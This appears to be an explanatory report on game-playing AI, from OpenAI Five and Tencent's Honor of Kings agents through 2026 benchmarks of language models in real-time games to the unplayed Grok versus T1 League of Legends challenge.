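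Other evidence suggests that precise control mattered less than in AlphaStar's first matches. The June 2018 bots averaged 150 to 170 actions per minute. Blitz judged them about average at last-hitting, which means timing the final blow on a computer-controlled soldier to earn its gold, but they beat teams of players ranked in the top 10%. They also chose a strategy that had recently become popular among professionals, giving up their own easier-to-defend lane to attack the enemy's. Blitz said he had needed eight years of play and a tip from a professional team to learn it.

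In team fights, decisions and control are harder to separate. Berner and colleagues say the final version had a finely tuned sense of when attacking with a badly wounded hero was worth the risk. This takes judgement, but the program had exact figures for health, damage and spell timers, which a person would have to estimate in a fraction of a second. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* includes one assessment from the August 2018 event that nobody could beat the bots mechanically, only by using fog, items and abilities in ways they didn't expect. Irpan thought that by the OG match the bots looked like a player with very good mechanics, and that a person could have made the same plays, though with great difficulty.

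Five also had an advantage in the draft, before the match began. Its network estimated its chance of winning at every moment of a game, including the first, so OpenAI could calculate the estimate for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of line-ups from the 17 heroes. At each turn, the program picked the hero that gave it the highest estimate, assuming that both sides would choose as well as possible from then on. After OG's first pick, its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%.

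OpenAI (2018) reports more extreme win estimates from the match against the commentators and former professionals. After the first draft, Five estimated a 95% chance of winning, though the human observers thought the line-ups were about even. It won in 22 minutes. In the third game, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for Five, which estimated a 2.9% chance of winning and lost.

These estimates are for games between copies of Five, so they partly measure how well each hero suits Five's style. Five valued Earthshaker less than human players do, for example, because it had trouble aiming one of his spells. But a good draft doesn't fully explain Five's wins, because it won two games against SG Esports in which both teams had the same heroes.

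Five's best-known unusual choice was the early buyback. A player whose hero has died can pay gold to return at once, and professionals usually save that option for the end of a match. Against OG, Five bought back early and kept up the pressure. According to Player.One, Brockman said this was no surprise, since AI tends to favour short-term gains. Irpan couldn't tell whether early buybacks were a good idea that people had missed or a quirk in a program that won anyway. Early buybacks take no dexterity, so human teams could copy them if they work.

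Five also moved its heroes between areas of the map more often than people do and gave more early gold to supporting heroes, who usually have the lowest priority for it. It used powerful spells with long recharge times sooner, while people tend to save them for a better moment. None of these habits requires fast reactions, although a team that reacts quickly and coordinates well may benefit more from them.

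### Playing alongside people

After the OG match, OpenAI put two commentators on each side and let copies of the network play the remaining heroes. Until then, the network had played only with copies of itself. Sheever, one of the commentators, said that a bot had sacrificed its hero for her, apparently because it trusted her to know what she was doing, though she said she obviously didn't.

Her story shows how this teamwork can fail. A sacrifice makes sense if the teammate then plays as a copy of the network would, but a person may not. Even so, testers said they felt supported by the bots and learned from them, and the researchers were surprised that the bots cooperated so well with people without special training. During Arena, people played 35,466 cooperative games, almost five times the number of competitive ones. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison between mixed teams and all-human or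 all-bot teams, so it isn't known how much skill the bots lost with human partners.

### Honor of Kings

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Tencent's Honor of Kings agents. As with OpenAI Five, one network controls every hero, learns mainly through self-play and doesn't look ahead during a match. As with AlphaStar, a value network received information about the enemy's hidden units during training, which improved the agents.

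Tencent's main advance was a pool of 40 heroes, which allows 43,586 times as many pairs of line-ups as Five's pool of 17. An agent that meets a random line-up in every game sees each combination too rarely to learn from it, and has to learn all 40 heroes at once while its teammates and opponents still play them badly. Tencent therefore divided the training into three stages.

First, the team split the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate network on each. Within each group, two fixed lineups of five heroes always played each other. The team used human match records to choose lineups that each won about half the time.

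Next, it combined the four networks into one through distillation, training a "student" network to reproduce the output of its "teachers". The student played in the teachers' fixed line-ups and learned to match their move probabilities and estimates of future rewards, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. The student was slightly weaker than its teachers but could play all 40 heroes.

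In the last stage, the student continued training through self-play with random line-ups. By then it could play each hero, so training could focus on combinations of heroes.

The whole process took 14 days on 320 graphics chips and 35,000 processors. After 20 days on the same hardware, a network that trained on random line-ups from the start was still 400 Elo points below the team's target, so it would win about one game in 11 against an agent at that level.

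The larger pool also ruled out OpenAI's drafting method, because there were too many line-ups to check. Tencent used tree search, as in Go, to choose heroes. A draft ends without a winner, so the team trained a small network on 30 million self-play matches to predict a line-up's win rate, and a second network to judge unfinished drafts. Teams drafted this way won 86% of games against teams with random heroes and 68% against teams that picked the heroes with the highest win rates.

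Between February and April 2020, the agents played 42 matches against professional teams and won 40. The professionals could pick their best heroes from the pool of 40, buy any item and try different strategies each week. An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches against professional teams. For the first five days of May, Tencent opened the agents to players at about the game's top rank. They could play as often as they liked and earned a title and in-game rewards for winning. The agents won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%. The paper doesn't report whether a few players accounted for a large share of the 14,767 human wins, as a few teams did in Arena.

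| | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Tencent's agents, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 17 of 117 | 40 of 101 |
| Other limits on the rules | No control of several units at once | None reported |
| Average reaction time | 217 ms | 193 ms |
| Record against professional teams | 12–0 from October 2018 | 40–2 |
| Record against the public | 7,215–42, all levels | 627,280–14,767, top ranks only |

The team measured its agents' speed in more detail than OpenAI did. The agents averaged 80.5 actions per minute and top players 80.3. Averages can hide bursts of fast play, as AlphaStar's first matches showed, but the bursts were similar too. The agents spent 5% of their time above 300 actions per minute and top players 4%. The agents still reacted slightly faster than a typical person, and the team didn't test them with a longer delay.

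The best evidence for better strategy comes from the professionals who copied the agents. Human teams usually open with certain types of hero in each lane, but the agents seldom did. A professional coach called the way the agents divided resources "a bit weird but effective". When his players tried parts of it, they earned slightly more gold and experience in some phases of the game. They also learned that some marksmen, who usually start in the bottom lane, do well in the middle. People could use these ideas with ordinary reactions, so at least part of the agents' advantage didn't depend on speed.

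### Research since 2020

In October 2020, Tencent was training a version of its Honor of Kings AI that could play all 101 heroes. It had also put weaker versions into the game as opponents for ordinary players, and used similar agents to test how changes to a hero would affect the game's balance. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues in which an AI learned to draft heroes from self-play matches. Li and colleagues' 2025 review still uses Dota 2 and Honor of Kings as its examples of AI in MOBAs.

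Some newer models describe matches instead of playing them. In *MOBA-VL*, Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 860 professional matches of League of Legends, Dota 2 and Honor of Kings and their English commentary. The model receives one frame a second and writes a line of commentary for each. It mentioned 42% of the key events in the test matches, up from 34.5% before the researchers added a reward for covering them. A program that played from the same frames would have to detect far more and act on it in time.

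## Does the skill survive when the game changes?

Strategic generalisation here means playing equally well when maps, characters, rules or opponents differ from those met in practice. It matters for League of Legends because Riot changes the game about every two weeks. OpenAI Five could play 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and Tencent's agents could play 40 of the 101 in Honor of Kings.

People can carry their skill over to a changed game to a considerable degree. DeepMind described TLO, the StarCraft professional who lost 5–0 to AlphaStar in December 2018, as a top Zerg player who also played Protoss, a race with different units and buildings, at Grandmaster level. There is no record of how much he had practised Protoss. DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each race.

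### Centuries of practice

The programs practised far more than any person could. Each agent in the first version of AlphaStar played up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days, and OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run and 29 million in its 40-day run.

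Vinyals and colleagues give no such total for the final AlphaStar, but their training speeds allow an estimate. The system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each main agent over 44 days, and a step covered about 0.37 seconds of play, which makes about 2,200 years of play per main agent. The system trained on its data twice, so if the 50,000 figure counts both uses of each step, the total is about 1,100 years.

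Greg Brockman of OpenAI has suggested that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a Dota professional. The last column compares each program with the 20,000-hour figure in all three games, assuming a game of Go takes two hours.

| Program | Practice | In hours | Multiple of a professional's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, first version, per agent | Up to 200 years | 1.75 million | About 90 |
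| AlphaStar, final version, per main agent | About 1,100 to 2,200 years | 10 to 20 million | About 500 to 1,000 |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 45,000 years | 394 million | About 20,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | 4.9 million games | 10 million | About 500 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million games | 58 million | About 2,900 |

The comparison is rough because it leaves out the human games that AlphaStar learned from before it played any of its own. It also omits what people know before they start, such as how to read a map or that a wounded enemy will probably run away.

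Much of the gap comes from how little the programs learn from each game. Berner and colleagues found that early in training, using each piece of play two or three times could halve OpenAI Five's learning speed, and using it eight times could stop the agent from ever becoming competent. A person can rewatch one bad defeat several times and learn something new each time.

### New maps and new heroes

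AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar map. Blizzard changed the maps on the public ladder a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind didn't retrain AlphaStar. It played only on the four of the seven maps that had been there before the change. Human players can also exclude up to three maps, so this wasn't an unfair advantage.

AlphaStar first learned from human games played on versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, and its ladder test took place on a later version, balance patch 4.9.3. However, it had 44 days of league training in between. If the league games used a newer version, AlphaStar had centuries of play in which to adjust.

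A larger change to the game could be harder to adapt to, because AlphaStar's method needs human games to copy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that imitation works only where many demonstrations exist. After a patch that added new units, people would have to provide the first good examples.

Varied practice helps agents cope with changes to a game. DeepMind's Quake agents trained on randomly generated maps, so they were used to playing on new ones. Testers who beat them on one fixed map couldn't do so when the map kept changing.

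OpenAI had more trouble with heroes. Going from five heroes to 18 had barely slowed training, so after its defeats at The International in August 2018 the team spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25. According to OpenAI, the system's play with the additional heroes reached about the 95th percentile of Dota players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI hadn't found the reason, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents, or that they might need more time to catch up with the heroes the network had already mastered.

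A later experiment by Berner and colleagues looks more encouraging. A network training with 80 heroes learned at about 0.8 times the speed of one training with 17, and they suggested that a full-scale run with the larger pool would need only about 20% more training. However, the experiment covered only early training, and the test games used the same five heroes for every network. It therefore measured how much the extra heroes slowed the learning of those five, and didn't show that the network could play all 80 well.

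The 25-hero trial is the better guide to what happens near professional level, although Tencent's staged training later brought 40 heroes to that level. Both teams added heroes by training their networks with them, and neither tested a hero that the network had never played.

### Carrying a network through a patch

Valve updated Dota 2 while OpenAI Five was training, and OpenAI kept adding items, inputs and actions. Such changes usually mean training a new network from scratch, because the old one is not built to take in the new information. OpenAI instead modified the trained network and continued training it, a technique Berner and colleagues call surgery. OpenAI used it more than 20 times in ten months.

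Surgery changes the network's structure while keeping its behaviour the same at first. Suppose one unit in the network computes 0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold, and OpenAI wants to add a timer for the next power-up. The altered unit computes

0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold + 0 × timer

which gives the same result as before. If the timer turns out to be useful, training moves its weight away from zero. To add whole units inside the network, the team gave them random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The rest of the network ignored them until training found a use for them.

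When a patch changed the rules of Dota 2, OpenAI usually switched the training games to the new version and found that the old network played well enough to adapt. Where possible, it introduced a change gradually, raising the share of training games that used it from 0% to 100%. Without this step, a small change could damage the whole strategy. When OpenAI first let OpenAI Five decide when to buy back a dead hero, the network did this worse than the hand-written rule it replaced. Both teams in self-play were now misusing buybacks, so Five began adapting the rest of its play to bad buybacks, and its overall skill fell.

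Surgery didn't cope with everything. OpenAI dropped one of its 18 heroes, Lich, after version 7.20 of Dota 2 changed his abilities significantly.

The technique's most impressive success came in April 2019, when OpenAI moved Five to a new version of Dota eight days before it beat OG. This was very fast in calendar time, but Five trained at an average of 250 years of play a day, or about 2,000 years in eight days. A professional practising ten hours a day would have had 80 hours with the new version.

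To find out what surgery had saved, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and the network. The table gives computing in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day). The last row is a simple multiplication, and the team would probably have made fewer changes if each had taken two months.

| Approach | Time | Computing |
|---|---|---|
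| OpenAI Five, with surgery | 10 months | 820 |
| Rerun, once from scratch | 2 months | 150 |
| A restart after each of 20 changes | 40 months | 3,000 |

Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, after training with about a fifth of the computing power. Surgery used much less computing power than constant restarts would have, but it left a weaker player than a fresh start did. Berner and colleagues report that Five's skill levelled off lower than Rerun's and describe the problem as unsolved. One possible cause is that habits from earlier versions of the game are hard to unlearn.

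Training from scratch also caused problems. OpenAI added Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that a hero can lose by dying, five months into Five's training. When it tried training agents with the item from the start, they got worse as they began to use it and improved again when OpenAI banned it. The researchers suspect that Five could handle the item because its heroes already shared their rewards fully by the time it appeared.

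At Rerun's training speed, Riot would release four League of Legends patches before a new network was ready. To keep up, a team would need to use surgery or a similar method, or train far faster.

OpenAI didn't report how much Five's strength dropped on the first day of a patch, or compare its recovery with that of professionals. The nearest evidence on human adaptation comes from StarCraft professionals facing a new opponent, Tencent's ROA-Star. Each played it 20 times and did better as they learned its style, with only a week between their two sessions. A direct test would give professionals and a program the same unfamiliar hero on the same day and compare their results after 20 games and after 200.

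### Can practice buy general ability?

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that victories like these are almost no evidence of general ability. He distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. His measure took into account how much built-in knowledge and practice a system needed, and how different the new tasks were from those it had met.

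He argues that a strong human chess player must be good at learning in general, because nobody is born knowing chess and people have limited time to practise. A machine can reach the same skill in other ways, either by using knowledge of the game that its designers built in or by practising without limit.

Chollet illustrates the second way with a simple program that stores situations with the right response to each, then looks up the most similar one when it meets a new situation. He argues that such a program could master any video game, because a simulator can supply as many examples as it needs, but would be helpless in a different game. He suggests that neural networks work similarly, and describes them as capable only of local generalisation, meaning that they handle new examples of a familiar task. In his scheme, even testing an agent on new levels from the same level generator counts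 as local, which would include the Quake agents' random maps.

He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when skill is the goal. If the aim is to beat League of Legends professionals, 45,000 years of practice isn't an objection to a program that does it. He objects to treating such a program as progress towards general intelligence, as OpenAI did with Five.

The practice figures support him. By his measure, a program that needs thousands of times as much practice as its opponents is a poor learner even if it wins every match. OpenAI's trouble with 25 heroes also supports his view. So does the cyclic attack that lets amateurs beat KataGo, because a single unfamiliar shape defeats a program that is otherwise far stronger than any human.

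Some of Chollet's evidence is weaker. He wrote that ordinary players had found ways to beat Five reliably within days of its public release, but Five lost only 42 of its 7,257 public games, ten of them to one team, so few teams can have beaten it reliably.

The networks also learn more than the comparison with a lookup program suggests. AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games contained about four billion positions, a tiny fraction of those possible in Go. Moving one stone by one point can reverse the result of a game, so copying the answer from the most similar stored position would often fail. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, reached professional strength in positions it had never seen. This is good generalisation within one game, but it is still local by Chollet's definition.

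Unlimited practice also produced ideas that people could use. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and then came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known. Professional Go players' opening moves improved after Go programs appeared, and a professional team copied parts of the Honor of Kings agents' play. The programs therefore did more than memorise what their designers knew.

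But a program can make a useful discovery and still learn inefficiently. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, the zigzag captures that beginners learn first, only late in training. People can grasp the idea from a few examples and apply it across the whole board, whereas the program needed a huge number of games.

The training method generalises better than any program it produces. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in nearly the same way, but with a separate network for each game. Vinyals and colleagues say that most of AlphaStar's techniques would work in other domains. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to build AlphaTensor, which finds faster ways of multiplying matrices. Chollet, who had observed in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been applied outside board games, would credit the intelligence to the people who adapted the method.

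Chollet's definition also has critics. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to it but questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles he designed to test his idea may measure skill at one class of puzzle. Neither objection supports the claim that winning at Dota demonstrates general ability.

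Falling training costs are a better practical reply, though they come from two kinds of improvement. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, became much stronger than DeepMind's earlier program with about one thirtieth as many self-play games. It learned more from each game, which would count as an improvement under Chollet's measure. The Generals.io agent improved mainly because a faster simulator let it play far more games, which would not count. Either kind of improvement could help someone who only wants a program that stays ahead of professionals after every patch.

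## Can general-purpose models play real-time games?

Almost every program described so far is a specialist agent, trained for one game. A general-purpose model is a large language or vision-language model not built for any one game. A researcher can describe the rules and controls to it, show it the screen and ask for the next move, so adapting it to a patch might only require a new description.

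A general-purpose model can play a real-time game by choosing every action itself during the match, or by writing a program beforehand that plays without it. In tests from 2026, the strongest models mostly failed when they had to choose actions while a game kept running. The programs they wrote did much better, and the best one beat every level of computer opponent built into StarCraft II.

### Pausing the game

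Large models take seconds to answer, and a real-time game continues while they do. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, on a version of Snake in which the snake takes 1.5 steps a second. The model's median reply took 14 seconds, so the snake had moved 21 squares by the time the chosen turn took effect.

Many researchers avoid this problem by pausing the game while the model thinks. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 170 tasks in 34 browser games, so that scores reflect the quality of decisions and not the speed of responses.

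Running the same tasks with and without pauses shows how many failures come from delay and how many have other causes. Claude Opus 5, for example, solved 70% of one set of tasks when the game paused for it and 14% when the game kept running. The 30% it failed with the game paused must have causes other than slowness, such as misreading the screen or choosing a bad plan. Delay caused the 56-percentage-point drop, because nothing else about the tasks changed.

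Even when the game pauses while the model thinks, its score depends on how well it reads the screen and handles the controls as well as on its strategy. Pausing also gives the model a reaction time of zero, since each action takes effect in exactly the position the model saw. No person has that advantage, so a paused score can overstate how good the model's decisions would be at human speed.

### What delay costs

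Four studies from 2026 ran paired tests of this kind.

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 12 new games for *OmniGameArena* so that models couldn't rely on having read about them. In the delayed condition, they froze the game during each request, measured how long the model itself took, and then let the game run for that long before applying the action. This excluded network delays, but it worked only for the four models that gave reliable timings.

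Pan and colleagues tested models on 180 tasks in six simple types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The models received a text description instead of a picture, and each command stayed in force until the next one arrived. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as 260 lines in Tetris.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 20 game tasks and 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction without exceeding a price limit. For *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had AI coding agents build 100 minigames that could run at normal speed, in slow motion or with pauses. In one, the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving in three dimensions.

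| Study | Model | Measure | Paused | Delayed or running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Score in a shooting game, 0 to 1 | 0.464 | 0.056 |
| Lin and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Score in a shooting game, 0 to 1 | 0.362 | 0.180 |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-6.1-sol | Average progress, 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 1.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | Jev, a fast decision model | Average progress, 0 to 100 | 28.3 | 13.5 |
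| Tang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Tasks solved | 70% | 14% |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tasks solved | 70% | 24% |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | GPT-6 Astra | Minigames solved | 75% | 9% |

GPT-5.5's score in the shooting game fell by 0.408, or nearly 90%. GPT-5.5 was also the slowest of the four models, taking about 16 seconds per decision, while the others took four to seven.

Aggarwal and Welleck's slow-motion tests give the clearest evidence that speed is the main obstacle. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, solved 9% of the minigames at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower and 57% at 64 times slower. Slowing a game 16-fold helps a model about as much as answering 16 times faster would, so Astra would need to answer about 16 times faster to solve about half of these minigames at normal speed.

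Delay hurts players differently from game to game. In the shooting game, the target has moved by the time the shot arrives. In another of Lin and colleagues' games, where the player collects and delivers items before a deadline, delay mainly leaves the player with fewer turns. GPT-5.5 took 43 actions per game with pauses and 8 with the delay, but the quality of its decisions held up, with its score per action barely changing from 0.0059 to 0.0065.

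Slowness matters less when both sides are slow. In a delivery race, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten paused games. With the delay, it won five, lost three and drew two, even though it was much slower. Delay even seemed to help two models in a game where the floor falls away tile by tile, because the best plan there is to stand still until the tile underfoot is about to fall. But each model played only five games per condition, so the gain may be due to chance.

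### Thinking longer or answering faster

Users can tell many models to reason more or less before they answer. More reasoning usually helps when the game is paused. Tang and colleagues found that it raised the success rate of all six models they compared, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 42% to 58%. When the game kept running, more reasoning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 16% to 8%.

Part of a model's delay comes from the company's computers and not from how much the model chooses to think. To separate the two, Tang and colleagues also tested a clock that charges for tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces. If a model produces n tokens before acting, the game advances by

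n / 64 seconds

however long the reply really took. An answer of 320 tokens therefore costs five seconds. On this clock, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised that of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from 24% to 36%.

Models should think for as long as the situation allows, but current ones do this badly. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds per move, then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates and ran out of time on its first move. Tang and colleagues had another model classify 2,326 failed attempts. It attributed 19% to thinking for too long, 13% to the player acting when it should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% to missing a change on the screen. Most of the rest were unfinished attempts, errors in using the controls, or mistakes unrelated to time.

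Some companies now sell models that answer much faster. Jev, from TypeSafe, scores a list of possible choices instead of writing out an answer. In Pan and colleagues' games it took about half a second on average, compared with 19 seconds for GPT-6.1-sol. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for the models to answer, but Jev scored about nine times as high when the games kept running. Speed alone wasn't enough to play well, since none of the 13 models Pan and colleagues tested averaged more than 16.62 out of 100.

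Pan and colleagues then combined the two. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives from saved positions with the game paused, and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow. One instruction for Snake was to keep an escape route and not chase food into a dead end. The team adopted new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, which cost about $24, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The same instructions, without further changes, doubled the score of another fast model, StartLux 4B.

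The practice seems to have been essential. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the failures alone, Jev's average stayed at about 13, compared with 19 after one full round. The slow model supplies much of the strategy and the fast one carries it out, but the result is only a quarter of the way to the targets.

### Comparisons with ordinary players

Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online and had five of them attempt each task with a mouse and keyboard. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best model 31.7%. In the web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%.

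People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. Time pressure favoured the models in the web tasks, which had detailed and often unfamiliar rules that a model can read and apply quickly. The games were versions of popular ones, which some participants had probably played before. The models did worse than people in the games even though the people were ordinary volunteers, not skilled players.

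Aggarwal and Welleck's human baseline rests on much less evidence. One of the two authors, who had not seen the minigames before, tried 20 of them and solved nine, averaging 2.2 minutes each. Astra took 7.2 minutes and cost $4.50 per attempt. With so few tasks, the author's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%, which is still well above Astra's 9% at normal speed. With pauses, Astra solved 75%, so it seems to understand most of these tasks but lack the time to do them.

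None of these studies used expert players. Their games are also far simpler than League of Legends, so a model that can't steer a snake in real time has little chance of controlling a champion in a team fight.

### StarCraft II with help underneath

Language models have done better at StarCraft II, where researchers let them give orders without controlling individual units. In Wu and Hu's experiments, set procedures carry out the model's orders, including routines for attacking and defending. With GPT-4 Turbo, their agent won 75% of 20 games against level 5 of the ten built-in opponents. At level 6, its best result was winning 30% of 40 games, with GPT-4o mini. Wu and Hu compare level 5 to a beginner and level 6 to an above-average human player.

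Most of these wins seem to come from the play of a rule-based program and the scripts that carried out the orders, rather than from the model. The agent had a memory of 4,592 moments from five games that the program had won, and it often repeated what the program had done in a similar situation. Wu and Hu tested a version that relied on the stored games and added no new ideas from the model. It won 24 of 40 games at level 5, compared with 27 for the full agent, and 7 of 40 at level 6, compared with 12.

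*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the scripts with a second language model. A planner gives a command such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor turns it into a structured instruction with the exact units and locations. Two further checks catch commands that break the rules or that the player lacks the resources for. The executor's job proved hard for a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B in every role, only 48% of the decisions were valid, and the system won 55% of its games at level 6.

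The team then retrained the small model on its own winning games, keeping the actions that improved its economy and army over the next 30 seconds. Its share of valid decisions rose to 86%, and its win rate at level 6 rose to 72%. Against level 7, the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat, it won 73% of its games.

These systems show that a language model can maintain a workable plan for a whole match, but they provide little evidence about speed. In Wu and Hu's agent, scripts handle the execution. The opponents in both studies follow fixed routines and are weak by professional standards. AlphaStar's networks beat the "elite" built-in opponent in about nine games out of ten after learning only to imitate human players.

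### Writing a program that plays

A model that is too slow to act can write code that acts for it. Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run its own code during their live minigames, with the same screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions, and its success rate rose from 9% to 31%. For the moving keyboard, Astra wrote a script that found each key by matching its image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. In versions of the minigames that didn't require quick action, code raised the rate only from 66% to 74%, so its main benefit was speed.

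In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave a coding agent a description of StarCraft II, direct access to the game's programming interface, and an empty file. The agent had no deadline and no library like those hobbyists use to build StarCraft programs. Working alone in a single session, it wrote a controller in Python, tested it in games and revised it until it decided to stop. The finished controller then played on 16 maps and starting conditions that the agent hadn't seen, without making any calls to the model.

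| Model that wrote the controller | Opponent | Wins out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Elite | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Elite | 59% of games on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | Elite | 12, 16 and 16 in three sessions |
| Claude Fable 5 | Insane | 0 in every session |
| GPT-6 Astra | Insane | 16, 5 and 12 in three sessions |

Elite is the strongest built-in opponent that plays by the normal rules. Insane, the strongest overall, cheats by seeing through the fog of war and gathering resources faster than a player can.

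The agents improved their controllers much as a programmer would. In one session, a controller won a test game only after about 35 minutes of game time, just before the time limit. The agent replayed the game with extra logging and found that the army was wandering around the map because it had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. The agent added squads that searched the map systematically, and the controller won the same game in a third of the time. The final version won 14 of its 16 unseen games.

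The agents were less careful about when to stop. After about 12 minutes of work, one Astra session had produced a version that won all 16 games, but it kept revising and delivered one that won 12. Each session starts fresh, so results vary a lot against a hard opponent, as the scores of 16, 5 and 12 show.

The controllers' gains also carried over to weaker opponents but not to stronger ones. Those that Astra developed against Elite won none or one of six games against Insane, the next opponent Huang and Xiao had it train for. The controller that had won all 16 games against Insane won 59 of 60 across all ten levels. A person who beats Elite every time would probably do better against Insane than the controllers developed against Elite did, though nobody has run that comparison.

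On the other hand, an agent can write a new controller quickly. Astra's sessions against Elite averaged 14.3 wins within an hour. If a patch ruined a controller, an agent could write another the same day, though Huang and Xiao didn't test this. OpenAI, by comparison, needed two months to retrain its Dota 2 program from scratch.

Beating professionals would be much harder than beating the built-in opponents, which don't study a player's habits or invent new plans and which strong human players routinely beat. The controllers also act at machine speed. They read exact lists of units from the game, never misclick, and have none of the limits on actions and reactions that DeepMind placed on AlphaStar. Older StarCraft programs had the same advantages and still lost to strong amateurs, so speed surely helped but can't explain the whole result.

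Huang and Xiao also tested the method on an open-source version of Civilization, a turn-based game of building cities and armies. Fast commands give no advantage in this game, so the results give some idea of what the method can do without speed. Astra's three controllers each won all 16 of their games by conquest against one built-in opponent at normal difficulty. Under seven other sets of conditions, they won 221 of 300 finished games, losing mostly when they faced a second opponent. Claude Fable 5's controllers had won about 5% of their games at normal difficulty.

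The same comparison would be easy to make in StarCraft II, because the controllers are ordinary programs that researchers can slow down without retraining a network. Researchers could give the existing controllers AlphaStar's limit of 22 actions in five seconds and a quarter-second delay, then let Astra write new ones under the same limits.

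## How close is AI to beating League of Legends professionals?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI beating League of Legends professionals, or of a program that plays the full game at their level. The most direct test of general-purpose models in League, from November 2026, used basic tasks such as killing a beginner-level bot. The best model completed a quarter of the tasks, while two experienced human players completed all of them. A specialist agent would probably do much better, but nobody outside Riot has the access to the game needed to train one.

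### The Grok challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match in 2026 between the best human League of Legends team and Grok 5, the next large model from his company xAI (now SpaceXAI). According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*, the AI would have to watch the monitor through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and react and click no faster than a human. Musk added that Grok 5 should be able to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting.

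Musk didn't name a team, but fans tagged T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third world championship in a row. T1 replied "we are ready, R U?" with a clip of its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok. Riot co-founder Marc Merrill answered "let's discuss". Most commenters thought T1 would win easily, according to Sheep Esports (2025). The American veteran Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he ever lost to Grok.

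At a press conference in Seoul on 18 December, Faker said he was looking forward to the match and that AI had already surpassed people at chess, but that he believed T1 would win (fnnews, *'Faker' Lee Sang-hyeok*, 2025). Asked in July 2026 about AI and the future of training, he said the research wasn't quite there yet (Northbyte, *Faker on MSI 2026*, 2026).

The match has not happened. xAI had planned to unveil Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In April, IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported that the match had no date and that Riot had not officially commented on hosting it. It also mentioned rumours, unconfirmed by xAI, that some accounts with high win rates on the Korean server were an AI in training. No date or result has become public since.

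SpaceXAI instead released a series of smaller updates. Grok 4.5 came out in July (Axios' *Scoop*), Grok 4.6 in August (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), and Grok 4.7 in the autumn. On 10 November, Musk said Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). The same day, he suggested Grok 5 might be two or three months away (新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026). That would be January or February 2027, too late for a match in 2026.

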